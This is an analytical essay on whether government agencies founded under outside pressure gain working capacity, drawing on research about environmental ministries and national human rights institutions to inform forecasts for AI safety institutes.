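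The pessimists and optimists disagree most sharply about whether founding an agency relieves the pressure on a government or adds to it. Probably both happen, depending on whom the government hires and who can complain. Chemists who want to do their jobs, in a country with a free press, are more likely to cause trouble for an inactive ministry than political appointees whom journalists cannot reach.

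### From motives to expected outcomes

These explanations lead to the following expectations, which are deductions from theory and still need comparison with what the older agencies did.

| Main motive for founding | Early sign | Expected later course |
|---|---|---|
| Matching an international model | Founding timed to a summit or an expert's visit; standard design with no local changes | Long survival with little capacity, unless staff or activists take up the stated purpose |
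| Satisfying a lender or treaty partner | Founding just before a payment or deadline; foreign money pays the salaries | Growth while money and checks continue, then stagnation or decline |
| Attracting trade or investment | Ministers advertise the agency to investors; a rival country has just founded one | Good services for companies; weak enforcement if companies prefer it |
| Repeating another country's success | Officials studied results beforehand and changed the design; early hiring of specialists | Steady growth, with redesign or closure if results disappoint |
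| Answering demand at home | A scandal, disaster or campaign; powers and a budget in the first law | Early growth, then cuts if attention fades and opponents organise |
| A sincere aim without the means | Other agencies of the same government are just as small; repeated attempts to fill posts | Slow growth as money and skills become available |

Real cases seldom fit a single row of the table. Suppose a country founds a data protection authority modelled on its neighbour's, after a scandal at a telephone company and a month before a trade agreement takes effect. The trade minister wants the agreement, the justice minister wants a working authority and the prime minister wants the scandal to go away. The case then fits rows that predict growth, stagnation and reversal, so the table gives no usable prediction.

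A more serious problem is that researchers often infer the motive from the outcome. An agency stayed small, so the government must have founded it for show. Reasoning like this can make a worthless theory look good. Imagine forty agencies, of which twenty grew, and suppose that the founding motive in fact made no difference. In twenty cases the records are clear: ten sincere foundings and ten ceremonial ones, with five agencies in each group growing. In the other twenty the records are ambiguous, and ten of those agencies grew. A historian who knows how each story ended labels these ten sincere and the remaining ten ceremonial. There are now twenty agencies under each label, and growth looks like this:

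- sincere: 5 + 10 = 15 of 20, or 75%
- ceremonial: 5 + 0 = 5 of 20, or 25%

The historian has found a large effect of motive where there was none. To avoid this error, whoever classifies the motives should use only documents from before the founding or shortly after it, should not know what became of the agency, and must be free to answer "unclear".

Even when agencies are classified carefully, some early signs of a government's motives also affect the outcome directly. A small first budget may reveal that a government wasn't serious, but it also makes slow growth more likely regardless of motive, because officials often base next year's budget on this year's. For a forecast, it may be better to set motives aside and ask how often agencies with a particular early sign went on to grow. The theories would still help researchers choose which signs to record, and they suggest also recording who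 paid each agency's first salaries and which payment, summit or scandal came just before its founding.

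## Environmental ministries

Sweden set up the first national environmental authority in 1967, and within ten years most rich countries had one. Researchers have documented this spread in detail and debated its causes. They have paid much less attention to what the ministries could do, so the evidence on capacity is patchy.

### How the ministries spread

Kern, Jörgens and Jänicke (2001), in *The diffusion of environmental policy innovations*, followed the first wave through the industrial countries. They counted either a ministry or an agency with similar powers, such as the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Busch and Jörgens (2005), in *The international sources of policy convergence*, counted ministries separately in 43 countries, 25 of them industrialised and 18 in Central and Eastern Europe. Both studies plot the spread as a curve, and their text gives these points along it:

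| Date | Countries with an environmental authority | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1967 | Sweden | Kern and colleagues |
| 1970 | Britain and the United States join | Kern and colleagues |
| From 1971 | Nine more industrial countries in quick succession, including Japan, France and Canada | Kern and colleagues |
| 1977 | 23 industrial countries (over two-thirds of the OECD, the club of mostly rich democracies) and 5 socialist ones | Kern and colleagues |
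| 1996 | Spain, the last OECD member to follow | Kern and colleagues |
| 2003 | 42 of the 43 countries have a full ministry; the United States has only its agency | Busch and Jörgens |

The industrial countries founded one environmental authority in the 1960s and at least 22 in the 1970s. The pace then slowed until the late 1980s. *Explaining National Environmental Performance* places the second wave of national environmental programmes mainly in developing countries and in economies leaving communism.

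*The Global Spread of Environmental Ministries* (Aklin and Urpelainen, 2014) extends Busch and Jörgens's dataset to the rest of the world. The University of Gothenburg's Quality of Government Institute (QoG) distributes the extended dataset. According to QoG's *Environmental ministry establishment*, a country gets a 1 in the year it founded a national environmental ministry and a 0 in every other year from 1960 to 2010.

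Adding up the entries coded 1 by decade could count much the same ministry more than once where states split or merged, because the list has separate entries for Czechoslovakia, the Czech Republic and Slovakia, and for Germany, East Germany and West Germany. The coding also doesn't reflect later changes. The Netherlands merged its environment ministry into a larger one responsible for infrastructure in 2010, but the dataset does not distinguish such a ministry from one that stayed independent.

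Busch and Jörgens also counted environmental agencies, which do research, compile data and advise ministries. They found one in 18 of the 25 industrialised countries and 8 of the 18 in Central and Eastern Europe. Overall, 60% of the sample had an agency, while 98% had a ministry. The difference matters for AI safety institutes because their work is closer to an agency's than to a ministry's. Governments may be slower to found bodies that need scientists than to found ministries, although some ministries presumably did the technical work themselves.

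### Imitation or a common problem

Busch and Jörgens thought it implausible that the two surges, in the early 1970s and the early 1990s, were simply each government reacting to its own pollution, because the problems had been on political agendas for decades and did not suddenly get worse at those times. Contact between governments, however, had increased. The OECD created an environmental committee in 1970. The UN held its Stockholm conference and founded its Environment Programme in 1972, and held another large conference in Rio de Janeiro in 1992. The Stockholm declaration asked states to entrust "appropriate institutions" with managing the environment, but no treaty obliged them to found a ministry. Busch and Jörgens concede that the timing alone does not prove diffusion.

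Portugal founded an environmental agency in 1971, when the environment hardly featured in its politics. West Germany founded one in 1974 without an acute crisis or much public pressure, because a new government wanted credit for reforms. According to Kern and colleagues, German officials had visited the American EPA the year before to collect ideas for their own agency, so they seem to have been learning from it more than creating an agency for show. Kern and colleagues also point out that a new ministry is easy to copy. A government can add one without reorganising anything else.

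Eleven of the 18 Central and Eastern European countries founded an environmental ministry within three years of becoming sovereign. They were short of money and had more urgent problems, so Busch and Jörgens infer that they wanted to satisfy international expectations. The inference seems plausible but not very strong, because a new state has to assemble a whole cabinet at once, and one more ministry costs little.

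The same 18 countries were more likely to write a plan when loans depended on it. In 1992 the World Bank began to require borrowers to prepare a national environmental action plan, and by 2003 all 18 had one. A 1997 UN resolution asked every member to complete a sustainable development strategy by 2002 but offered no money, and only 10 of the 18 complied. Busch and Jörgens think most of the others lacked the administrative capacity for a second plan and gave priority to the one tied to loans. Nearly all 18 had founded environmental ministries by then, but many still struggled to write two plans in a decade.

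### Statistical studies of adoption

In *The Nation-State and the Natural Environment over the Twentieth Century*, Frank, Hironaka and Schofer (2000) tested the world polity explanation across countries worldwide. They used event-history analysis, which estimates the chance that a country without a ministry will create one in a given year. If four of 100 countries without a ministry create one in a year, the chance for that year is 4%. If the chance rises to 8% in years when more international environmental organisations exist, and pollution and income are no different, the extra four percentage points suggest an international influence.

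They applied the method to national parks, national chapters of international environmental associations, memberships of intergovernmental environmental organisations, laws requiring environmental impact assessments, and environmental ministries. In all five cases, global factors explained adoption better than domestic pollution or wealth did. The effect was strongest in countries with dense ties to the rest of the world and many "receptor sites", meaning domestic organisations, such as scientific bodies, that can pick up ideas from abroad.

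The sociologist Frederick Buttel objected that the spread of environmental laws and policies does not show that they improve the environment. His objection leaves the finding about adoption intact but undermines reading it as good news. Hironaka describes how researchers in her tradition responded by studying outcomes such as deforestation and emissions. That was a reasonable answer to Buttel, but it went straight from the founding of ministries to the state of the environment without examining the ministries' capacity.

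Aklin and Urpelainen asked why some countries responded to international attention sooner than others. They examined when countries founded environmental ministries between 1960 and 2009, and argued that domestic events can make a country more receptive to foreign pressure, offers of help and lessons from abroad. A country was most likely to found a ministry when it was becoming a democracy while environmental problems were prominent internationally.

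AidData's *Credible Commitments and Environmental Aid* (2010) describes an earlier version of their study, which measured international prominence by the amount of environmental aid donors were giving, averaged over three years. This measure makes the result harder to interpret. Aid may rise because the world is paying attention, but it also gives governments money, so the measure can't distinguish a government that had changed its mind from one that wanted the money. The ministry's future after the aid stops would probably depend on which motive the government had.

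AidData also reports that countries belonging to more environmental treaties received less environmental aid, other things being equal. One explanation is that donors choose countries with little capacity in order to build it. If so, a simple comparison of aided and unaided ministries would make aid look useless or even harmful, because the aided ministries started out weaker.

### What the ministries had to work with

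More than 180 countries now have a framework environmental law, and hundreds of ministries and agencies are responsible for carrying these laws out. Many still struggle to do so effectively or consistently, some after decades of practice. Hironaka calls them "frequently ineffective" at fulfilling their mandates, but "frequently" might mean 30% or 80%, and forecasting requires a more precise figure.

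In *Inside the Black Box of Environmental Bureaucracy*, Greenstein combined several existing datasets to compare 42 national environmental agencies on six continents. He recorded how independent they were, what kind of people managed them, which functions they had and how they dealt with citizens, and found large differences. He describes the study as one of the first of its kind and says little is known about how such features vary between countries.

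Greenstein also looked for associations between these features and greenhouse gas emissions, local pollution and biodiversity. Such associations would be a better test of whether agencies matter than founding dates. But comparing agencies at one time cannot show which of them began as shells, and 42 agencies with good data probably have more capacity than 42 picked at random. In a later project, *Bureaucratic Professionalism and its effects on C02 Mitigation* (2025), Greenstein examines whether emissions depend on hiring by merit, stable careers and protection from political interference. These qualities are worth recording for any agency because a count of filled posts does not measure them.

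Staff numbers over time are available for a few rich countries. Mol's *The environmental nation state in decline* (2016) collects them for 13 OECD members, mostly from annual reports and official websites. The percentages below are calculated from his figures.

| Body | Earlier staff | Later staff | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands, environment directorate | 1,000 (early 1990s) | 300 (2014) | −70% |
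| UK, environment and food ministry (DEFRA) | 7,000 (2002) | 2,100 (2014) | −70% |
| Canada, Environment Canada | about 10,000 (1991) | 6,400 (2014) | −36% |
| UK, Environment Agency | 10,500 (2001) | 10,600 (2014) | +1% |
| United States, EPA | 17,910 (1995) | 18,740 (2010) | +5% |
| Sweden, environmental protection agency | 500 (1996) | 530 (2014) | +6% |
| Norway, pollution control agency | 238 (1994) | 325 (2014) | +37% |
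| Germany, federal environment agency | 1,000 (2004) | 1,500 (2014) | +50% |
| New Zealand, environment ministry | 115 (1991) | 270 (2013) | +135% |
| Austria, federal environment agency | 200 (1995) | 479 (2014) | +140% |

Comparing an agency's staff numbers at only two dates can be badly misleading. Environment Canada fell below 5,000 staff in the late 1990s, recovered to about 7,000 by 2010 and then shrank again. Its staff fell by a third between 1991 and 2014 but grew by roughly 40% between the late 1990s and 2010. Britain's Environment Agency appears unchanged when only two counts are compared, but it had grown to 13,181 staff by 2010 and lost almost all of that growth in the next four years. Comparisons between countries are also risky because some figures are headcounts and others are full-time equivalents.

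### The argument that environmental ministries are in decline

Mol divides the history of environmental authorities in OECD countries into four periods. Governments built them up from the 1960s to the early 1980s. Their growth stalled in the 1980s, as governments began to favour markets over regulation and people grew disappointed with what the authorities had achieved. In the 1990s the authorities regained influence, partly through international agreements and partly by working more closely with other ministries and business. Mol argues that since about 2000 they have stagnated in most of these countries and declined in some.

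He reads the staff numbers as steady in five of the 13 countries (the United States, Japan, Finland, Sweden and Norway) and declining, often sharply, in five others (Britain, the Netherlands, Denmark, Canada and Australia). He puts Germany, Austria and New Zealand in a third group, where ministries shrank while executive agencies grew. New Zealand fits that group badly because its ministry, though it lost staff after 2009, was still more than twice as large in 2013 as in 1991. Norway also fits poorly among the steady countries, since its pollution agency grew by over a third.

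Mol's other evidence is also mixed. Between 1995 and 2012, environmental spending was flat or falling as a share of government spending in most of the European countries he considers, with Sweden the only exception. But that share can fall even when environmental spending rises, if spending on other things, such as pensions or health, grows faster. The EPA's inflation-adjusted budget was stable between 1990 and 2008.

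He also used World Economic Forum surveys that asked business leaders to rate their country's environmental rules and enforcement from 1 (lax) to 7 (stringent). The OECD average hardly changed between 2004 and 2014. Countries where national staff numbers had declined scored 0.4 to 0.5 points lower than those where they had held steady. This fits the idea that staff matter for enforcement, though the gap may well have existed before the cuts.

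In the same surveys, the average for all countries rose over the decade while the OECD average did not, so the rise must have come mostly from poorer countries outside the OECD, unless the set of countries surveyed changed. The surveys record the opinions of company executives, which could reflect new laws or louder complaints as easily as more inspectors. Still, they suggest that some ministries founded in the second wave were becoming harder for companies to ignore, while the older ones changed little.

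Mol traces the decline to an attempt to strengthen environmental policy. In the 1990s governments tried to build environmental aims into the work of ministries for transport, farming and the economy, and some merged their environmental ministries with others. This worked while the public cared about the environment. When interest waned, the merged ministries returned to their main work, and the environmental staff no longer had their own ministry to defend them. The Dutch merger left environmental matters with a junior minister.

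Environmental ministries had also drawn some of their prestige from international cooperation, which lost its own prestige as climate negotiations ran into trouble. Meanwhile, goods, waste and pollution increasingly crossed borders, and networks of companies, cities and campaigners began to set standards that had once been the ministries' job. The ministries had less and less control over results, but voters still blamed them for those results.

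Mol acknowledges that the decline might be temporary, as the stagnation of the 1980s was, and that governments had seldom dismantled an environmental authority altogether. He adds that the environment in OECD countries had not deteriorated overall, since local governments, companies and private certifiers had taken over some of the work. He still thinks a few tasks, such as handling a nuclear accident, need a state, and he worries that talk of decline could be self-fulfilling if officials use it as an excuse to do less.

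His argument concerns reversal in countries whose authorities had already worked for decades, so it is of very little help in judging whether a ministry that starts with twelve people and a borrowed office will ever work.

### Effects on pollution

In a 2005 study, Evan Schofer and Hironaka examined emissions of carbon dioxide and of CFCs, industrial gases that damage the ozone layer. They measured countries' ties to the world environmental regime, sociologists' term for the treaties, organisations and shared ideas about protecting the environment. Hironaka counts the study among several that found that states with close ties to world society tend to improve on measures such as greenhouse gases, CFCs, deforestation and pesticide use. Like other researchers, Schofer and Hironaka also found that international regimes have more effect as they become more elaborate.

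The study does not show that environmental ministries work, because it does not measure how strong they are. A country's number of ties to the regime may not reflect its ministry's strength. Citizens of countries with many ties might also have demanded cleaner air anyway.

The history of CFCs shows that a ministry may contribute little to a fall in emissions. In the 1970s the chemists Rowland and Molina warned that CFCs could damage the ozone layer. Media coverage was intense in the United States, which then accounted for nearly half of the world's CFC use, and consumers soon changed what they bought. The fall in CFC emissions therefore owed a good deal to the press and consumers.

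Hironaka would not regard this as a problem for her theory. She says most researchers look for a "smoking gun", a single law or agency they can link directly to an improvement, and usually find that its effect was negligible. She looks instead for a "bee swarm" of many weak influences, which can also strengthen one another. For example, an environmental law may achieve more in a country where campaigners complain when officials ignore it. Sometimes practice changes even before the policy does.

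This is a believable account of how societies change, but it is difficult to test. Hironaka accepts that it is usually impossible to list and measure all the influences. If a ministry had no detectable effect, she can still say it was one weak influence among many, so hardly any finding about a single ministry would count against her account. For someone forecasting one agency's capacity, the theory's main lesson is to look at the surrounding organisations as well as the agency.

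The improvements Hironaka describes are also relative. A country can emit less than it otherwise would while the world's total keeps rising, and she says that the gains are rarely as large as people hoped. Carbon dioxide remains the hardest case. *How the Montreal Protocol Saved the World Twice* (Zaelke, 2026) reports that the yearly growth in its atmospheric concentration has tripled, with a record rise of 3.5 parts per million in a single year.

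### Brazil and India

A ministry with staff and influence will not necessarily push for the policy outsiders expect. Aamodt (2018), in *Environmental Ministries as Climate Policy Drivers*, compared Brazil and India, two large developing countries that both adopted economy-wide climate policies. From 2005 Brazil's environmental ministry was a crucial force behind the country's efforts to cut greenhouse gas emissions, while India's was an obstacle to more ambitious policies.

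Aamodt traces the difference to three influences: whether the country had historically treated environmental policy as a domestic or an international matter, the ministry's formal role in climate negotiations, and the habits of thought about climate that its officials developed as a result. The negotiating role could matter because officials who spend years arguing that rich countries should cut emissions first may be reluctant to offer cuts at home. Once they offer a cut voluntarily, they can no longer trade it for concessions.

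Aamodt compares ambition and doesn't rank the two ministries by capacity. A researcher who measured success by climate policy would probably score India's ministry as weak, although blocking a policy can take as much skill and influence as promoting one. It would be safer to judge each ministry on tasks its own government had clearly assigned to it, such as issuing permits or inspecting factories.

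Brazil's ministry could have looked like a success in a study that ended in 2018 and like a reversal in one that ended in 2022. Jair Bolsonaro became president in January 2019, a month after Aamodt's article appeared, and his government weakened federal environmental enforcement. Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, who returned to office in 2023, set out to restore it.

### No base rate for working capacity

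No reliable figure exists for the share of environmental ministries that gained working capacity, or for how long they took. Mol says that hardly any national databases track environmental authorities over the years since 2000, and Greenstein's comparison shows how little data anyone has assembled for the world as a whole. The founding dates are good enough for the denominator of a base rate, but the numerator is missing because no one has followed a representative set of ministries from their founding and recorded when each could do its job.

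The closest substitute is Mol's data on decline. If his classification is right, 5 of 13 rich countries (38%) saw a clear fall in national environmental staff over roughly two decades. The sample is small, he chose the countries partly for their data, and the New Zealand case shows that the classification is debatable. The data also can't be used to estimate growth, because most of his figures begin in the 1990s, about twenty years after the first wave, when the EPA already had nearly 18,000 staff.

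A random sample of forty ministries from the QoG list would be enough for a usable estimate. A researcher could define working capacity in advance, then look up filled posts and completed inspections ten and twenty years after each ministry was founded. If 16 of the forty had reached the threshold after ten years, the estimated base rate would be 40%, with a margin of error of about 15 percentage points either way. The main difficulty would be missing records, which are probably most common for the weakest ministries. Leaving those ministries out would make the rate look too high.

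## National human rights institutions

Human rights institutions are better documented than environmental ministries, mainly because they grade one another. Researchers have also compared how often states tortured and killed people before and after founding these institutions. But the grades mostly cover legal design and the studies cover results, so anyone interested in capacity has to infer it from those.

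### How many there are

The political scientist Dongwook Kim counted 7 national human rights institutions in 1978 and 110 in 2004. Linos and Pegram, in *What Works in Human Rights Institutions?*, put the number at about 20 in 1990 and 121 in 2017. If the two counts are combined, the total grew by about 90 between 1990 and 2004 but by only 11 between 2004 and 2017. Growth may well have slowed as fewer countries were left without an institution, but differences in definition probably explain part of such a steep drop.

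A commission that investigates police torture clearly counts as a national human rights institution, but an ombudsman who deals with lost pension files is a harder case. Welch, who studied the institutions' effect on torture, mentions earlier research that treated classic ombudsmen as one of three types, alongside human rights commissions and human rights ombudsmen. Sweden has had a classic ombudsman since 1809 and several other countries had one before 1978, so Kim's figure of 7 must leave most of them out. Counts also depend on whether they cover countries or institutions, since the United Kingdom has three, and on whether they include a body once its law passes or only once it opens.

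The estimated pace of the spread depends less on these choices. Kim's figures give an average of 4.0 new institutions a year, and Linos and Pegram's give 3.7.

### The Paris Principles and the grades

Under the Paris Principles of 1993, a national human rights institution should have a broad mandate to promote and protect all human rights. According to a UN Human Rights Council document, a constitution or law should set out this mandate, affirm the institution's independence, and state its composition and the matters it can deal with. The General Assembly left each state free to choose the framework that suited it, so quite different bodies can comply.

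The Global Alliance of National Human Rights Institutions (GANHRI), the institutions' worldwide association, assesses their compliance with the Paris Principles. Its Subcommittee on Accreditation reviews institutions that apply and gives them an A for full compliance or a B for partial compliance. GANHRI abolished a third grade, C, in 2017. Institutions with an A have the right to speak at the UN Human Rights Council and are reviewed again every five years. The Standard's *KNCHR retains top global human rights accreditation ahead of 2027 polls* reported that Kenya's commission had kept its A in November 2026, and listed adequate resources among the standards that reviewers apply. The grade should therefore reflect capacity to some extent, along with independence, mandate, powers and pluralism.

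Jensen's *Twenty-five years later, how much do national human rights institutions matter?* (2018) counted 78 institutions with A status among roughly 121, or 64%. GANHRI's *Chart of the Status of National Institutions* listed 91 with A status in November 2024. The increase of 13 doesn't show how many weak institutions improved, because some could be new institutions or older ones that had never applied before.

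Reviews have become stricter. A later UN Human Rights Council document says that reviews now draw on documented evidence from the institution and on information from civil society, and that institutions can appeal. The subcommittee sometimes downgrades institutions, as it did with Sri Lanka's in 2007, Honduras's in 2010, Thailand's in 2014 and Venezuela's in 2015.

But it can take many years to act. Front Line Defenders' *Joint Submission to GANHRI Regarding Review of the Accreditation Status* (2026), which comes from critics of India's commission, describes one such case. The subcommittee formally raised concerns about the commission in 2011 and repeated them in five later reports. In March 2025 it recommended a downgrade and allowed a year for improvement. The commission challenged the recommendation and lost in December 2025, and the final review then moved from March to November 2026.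 In early December 2026, Shrivastava's *International Downgrading Of NHRC Shows Downslide Of Indian Human Rights Protection Framework* (2026) reported remarks by Justice Ujjal Bhuyan about the commission's downgrading. His remarks suggest the review went against the commission, though he could have meant the earlier recommendation. Anyone who judged the commission by its grade alone would have seen no deterioration for some fifteen years.

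Recovering an A rating can take just as long. Senegal's commission lost its A in 2012. allAfrica's *Sénégal* reported in August 2026 that President Bassirou Diomaye Faye had made regaining it a national priority. He had told his justice minister to run an open process for appointing commissioners, and promised to look carefully at the commission's needs, including its premises. At the same meeting, the commission presented him with its annual reports for 2023, 2024 and 2025, so it had evidently been doing some work.

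Critics also dispute some of the A grades. Egypt's National Council for Human Rights kept its A in 2025, and its *NCHR Welcomes GANHRI's SCA Decision to Maintain Its "A" Status* (2025) presented the decision as a sign of international confidence in its independence and effectiveness. Less than three months later, the Egyptian Human Rights Forum published *Civil Society Organizations Question GANHRI's Continued "A Status" Accreditation* (2026). An A is reasonable evidence that an institution has a proper legal basis, but much weaker evidence that it could investigate the security services.

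### Whether abuse falls after a founding

Cole and Ramirez (2013), in *Conditional Decoupling: Assessing the Impact of National Human Rights Institutions*, studied whether the institutions change how governments behave. They tracked two sets of rights in more than 120 countries from 1981 to 2004. Physical integrity rights protect people from torture, unlawful killing and arbitrary imprisonment, while civil and political rights include voting, free speech and freedom of religion. A government that founds an institution may already be changing in other ways, and Cole and Ramirez tried to allow for this in their statistical models.

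After a country founded an institution, recorded abuses of physical integrity rose at first and then fell, with improvement appearing after about five years. This held for every type of institution. Civil and political rights did not improve. According to a summary by the Stanford Graduate School of Education, Ramirez attributes the difference to nearly every government agreeing that torture is a serious problem, while many don't feel the same way about limits on speech or voting.

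The early rise may not mean that founding a human rights institution makes torture more common. In their article, Cole and Ramirez say that the rise "may be due to" closer scrutiny or to a wider idea of what counts as abuse. In the Stanford summary, Ramirez attributes it more definitely to better reporting. He compares it to the effect of a new sexual harassment policy, which tends to produce more complaints at first because people feel able to make them.

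Better information can certainly make a country look worse. Clark and Sikkink (2013), in *Information Effects and Human Rights Data*, found traces of such changes both in the original reports on abuse and in two prominent datasets that researchers build from them. So the reporting explanation is plausible, but it has an awkward consequence for the later improvement. Here are three invented countries in which monitors record exactly the same number of abuses:

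| | Before founding | Year 2 | Year 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded abuses in each country | 200 | 300 | 180 |
| Country A: actual abuses (share recorded) | 1,000 (20%) | 1,000 (30%) | 600 (30%) |
| Country B: actual abuses (share recorded) | 1,000 (20%) | 1,000 (30%) | 1,000 (18%) |
| Country C: actual abuses (share recorded) | 1,000 (20%) | 1,500 (20%) | 900 (20%) |

Country A fits Ramirez's account. The institution looks better there than the records suggest, because actual abuse fell by 40% while recorded abuse fell by only 10%. In country B, monitors watched more closely for a few years, then lost interest, while the police went on as before. In country C, abuse actually got worse, perhaps because the government founded its commission to deflect criticism during a crackdown.

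Reporting explains the early rise in both A and B, so that explanation does not show that the later fall was real. If anything, it makes the fall more doubtful, because a measure that rose without any change in abuse could also fall without one.

Other evidence could help distinguish the three countries. Torture happens in secret, whereas a newspaper's closure is public, so better reporting should raise recorded torture much more than recorded censorship. Counts that don't depend on complaints, such as deaths in custody listed in mortuary registers, should stay flat in the early years in A and B but rise in C. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui checked a similar question about torture reports after states ratified a treaty, but found no clear answer.

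Closer scrutiny probably explains at least part of the early rise, because these institutions exist to find abuses. The later improvement is encouraging but less certain than the Stanford summary suggests.

### Indonesia and Argentina

Indonesia's commission is the most striking case in that summary. The dictator Suharto founded it in 1993, just before an international conference on human rights, and staffed it with generals. Critics said he only wanted the country to look good. But its members began to take the job at least somewhat seriously and identified prisoners held without a clear charge or trial. According to Ramirez, abuses had decreased overall five years later.

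In 1998, five years after 1993, an economic crisis and mass protests forced Suharto from power. The end of his dictatorship is much more likely to have caused a large change in the country's prisons than a commission he appointed. Setiawan (2013), in *Promoting human rights*, also describes the commission's mandate as stronger from 1998 on. The members' work while Suharto was still in power is better evidence of recoupling. They looked for people held without charge, which is part of the stated work of such a commission, and this evidence doesn't depend on how anyone rated Indonesia's human rights record.

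Argentina is harder to interpret. A change of government led to a commission on past abuses, but the economic downturn of the 1990s brought back excessive force, torture and arbitrary detention. New reforms followed under Néstor Kirchner, who became president in 2003, and reports of abuse again rose and then declined. Ramirez thinks this fits the pattern, but if the five-year count restarts with each new set of reforms, a great many histories would fit it.

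### Later studies of abuse

In 2017 Welch published an analysis of 153 countries from 1981 to 2007. He thought that a national human rights institution could make the UN Convention against Torture more effective by supplying information to courts and potential protesters. Among countries that had ratified the convention, those with an institution were less likely to be among the worst offenders.

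In a note to the same article, Welch estimated the effect of ratifying the convention in countries that already had an institution, and he got the opposite result. In his model, a country with an institution does better without the treaty than with it, which is odd if the two are supposed to reinforce each other. Welch defends his main comparison on the ground that most states ratify first (the most common year was 1987 for ratifying and 1996 for founding an institution), and he calls the other result a puzzle for future work. Independent courts had a larger effect on torture in his model than anything else he measured.

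Jensen describes two studies of Latin America whose results also favour the institutions. Erika Moreno examined 16 human rights ombudsmen between 1982 and 2011 and found statistically significant improvements in access to education, health care and housing. In 2015 she and Richard Witmer reported that violations of physical integrity were less likely where such offices existed. Much of the region was moving from military to elected government in the 1980s, when many of these offices did not yet exist, so the results depend heavily on how well the models separate the effect of an ombudsman from the effect of democracy.

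The studies tend to agree, at least on torture, but they all estimate average effects. An average improvement could come from a quarter of the institutions doing excellent work while the rest did nothing.

### Whether legal design makes the difference

To find out which institutions work, Linos and Pegram recorded 22 formal safeguards in the institutions of 107 countries. A safeguard here is a legal provision that protects an institution or allows it to act, such as a rule that makes its head hard to dismiss or a power to investigate complaints. They measured effectiveness by converting the GANHRI grades into numbers.

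In democracies, each additional investigative safeguard was associated with a grade 0.25 points higher. The researchers draw on results like this one to conclude that formal safeguards matter even under authoritarian governments.

One objection is that this reasoning is circular. The reviewers who award the grades compare an institution's founding law with the Paris Principles, which include many of the same safeguards. If reviewers simply gave one mark for each safeguard in the law, the number of safeguards would predict the grade perfectly, even if none of the institutions had ever operated.

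The real reviewers are less mechanical. In 2015 they called the Palestinian commission effective despite their concern that it had no founding statute. But they certainly read the laws, so some of the association between safeguards and grades must come from how the grades are assigned.

Linos and Pegram were aware of the problem and also asked 36 experts to judge the institutions. This gave them a measure that did not come from the accreditation committee, though the experts presumably knew which institutions had an A. In the survey, the total number of safeguards had no statistically significant link with effectiveness.

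The survey had so few experts that it could easily have missed a modest effect, and a total count of safeguards may hide an effect by combining useful safeguards with useless ones. Still, the claim that more safeguards make a better institution rests mainly on the grades, where circularity is a problem. Other evidence supports the narrower claim that particular powers help, especially the power to handle complaints.

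Handling complaints gives an institution allies. A woman who gets her widow's pension because an ombudsman rang the ministry has a reason to object if the government tries to close the office, and so do her relatives. After a few thousand such cases, the office has supporters across the country who may care little about human rights in general. AI safety institutes have no such complainants. They regularly deal with a handful of companies and some specialist officials, so they would need to find defenders elsewhere.

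Jensen warns that complaints can also overwhelm an institution that lacks staff, or leave it no time to address their causes. Some institutions have achieved a lot by means other than handling complaints. Australia, for example, amended 85 federal laws after a single national inquiry by the Australian Human Rights Commission.

### Peru and Chile

Peru's ombudsman had an unpromising start. The 1993 constitution created the office under President Alberto Fujimori, who had closed Congress the year before. Its governing law followed in August 1995, and it opened in 1996. The number of cases it took each year grew by an average of about 11.5%, from 16,478 in 1997, its first full year, to 130,616 in 2016.

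Chile was an established democracy when it founded its National Human Rights Institute in 2009. The institute can take certain grave crimes, such as torture, to court, but it has no general power to handle complaints. It has not worked better than Peru's institution, which was founded under Fujimori's authoritarian government, so the political setting alone does not determine how well an institution works. Linos and Pegram use the two countries to support their argument that handling complaints helps an institution win broad support.

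The comparison has some weaknesses. Fujimori fell in November 2000, so Peru's office grew mostly under democratic governments. The office was also about twenty years old in 2016, while Chile's institute was about six. And the two countries differ in too many other ways for the comparison to isolate the effect of a single legal power.

The caseload also measures demand. It shows that Peruvians knew about the office and thought it worth approaching, and they would hardly have kept doing so for twenty years if nothing ever came of it. It doesn't show how many of them got help. If the number of staff only doubled while the caseload grew eightfold, each employee had four times as many cases, and the office had less capacity relative to its task than in 1997.

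The 1997 figure is therefore more useful for judging how fast a new institution can get going. The ombudsman was taking more than 16,000 cases a year less than four years after the constitution created it, while an authoritarian president was still in office.

### Pressure from outside and attacks from inside

Lacatus (2019), in *Explaining institutional strength*, studied why some countries give their human rights institutions better legal protection. She rated institutions in 50 states in and around Europe from 1994 to 2017, using eleven indicators of their durability and their ability to enforce their mandate. The indicators mostly capture written rules, so they measure formal powers and legal protection more than capacity.

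The strongest predictor of improvement was whether the country had to meet conditions for joining the European Union. Participation in GANHRI's accreditation was also associated with stronger institutions, but mainly with more durable ones. Lacatus had expected this pattern where governments adopted an international model without being convinced by it, because they would protect the institution's existence but be less willing to give it enforcement powers. The finding fits world polity theory well. The effect of EU conditions extended to both durability and enforcement, perhaps because EU officials assess these institutions in their annual reports on candidate countries.

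The ombudsmen of Hungary and Poland were, by law, among the strongest in Europe. Both offices kept that legal strength while their governments carried out reforms that, according to Lacatus, violated human rights. She also saw weaknesses in Hungary's redesigned office that could make it less effective. Strong legal safeguards can evidently preserve an institution without enabling it to stop a determined government.

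Some governments attack the institution itself. Linos and Pegram earlier described institutions that hostile coalitions undermined for being too effective. UN experts have since warned of a wider trend. Radio Generation's *UN warns attacks on National Human Rights Institutions weaken rights protection* reports their account of smear campaigns and threats against staff. It adds that institutions also face unfounded prosecutions, shrinking budgets and laws that reduce their authority. GANHRI's findings indicate that threats are becoming more frequent and intense.

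Such attacks are a sign of capacity, because people have little reason to threaten an office that never investigates anything. Budget cuts are a more ambiguous sign, as those to Britain's commission showed. Part of the apparent increase in threats could also be due to better reporting, as with torture, because institutions can now report threats to a global association.

The base rate depends on whether researchers count institutions that worked before somebody weakened them. Suppose that twelve of twenty institutions can do their jobs within ten years of founding, and that governments later cripple four of them. A researcher who looks only at the twentieth year will find eight working institutions, or 40%, and may conclude that the other twelve never worked, even though 60% of the twenty worked at some point.

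### The missing share

The studies described here do not give the share of human rights institutions that gained working capacity. Jensen's overview draws on almost 200 publications, in which effectiveness is the dominant theme. It reports effects and describes what successful institutions have in common, but does not give this share. That literature may contain a figure, but one based on case studies should be treated with caution, because Jensen found that researchers had ignored the institutions of French-speaking Africa.

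The share of institutions with an A in 2018, 64%, is a poor measure of how often weak institutions improve. It includes institutions that began with plenty of staff and money, and some whose independence critics strongly dispute, such as Qatar's. It also leaves out any institution that worked well but had a defective founding law.

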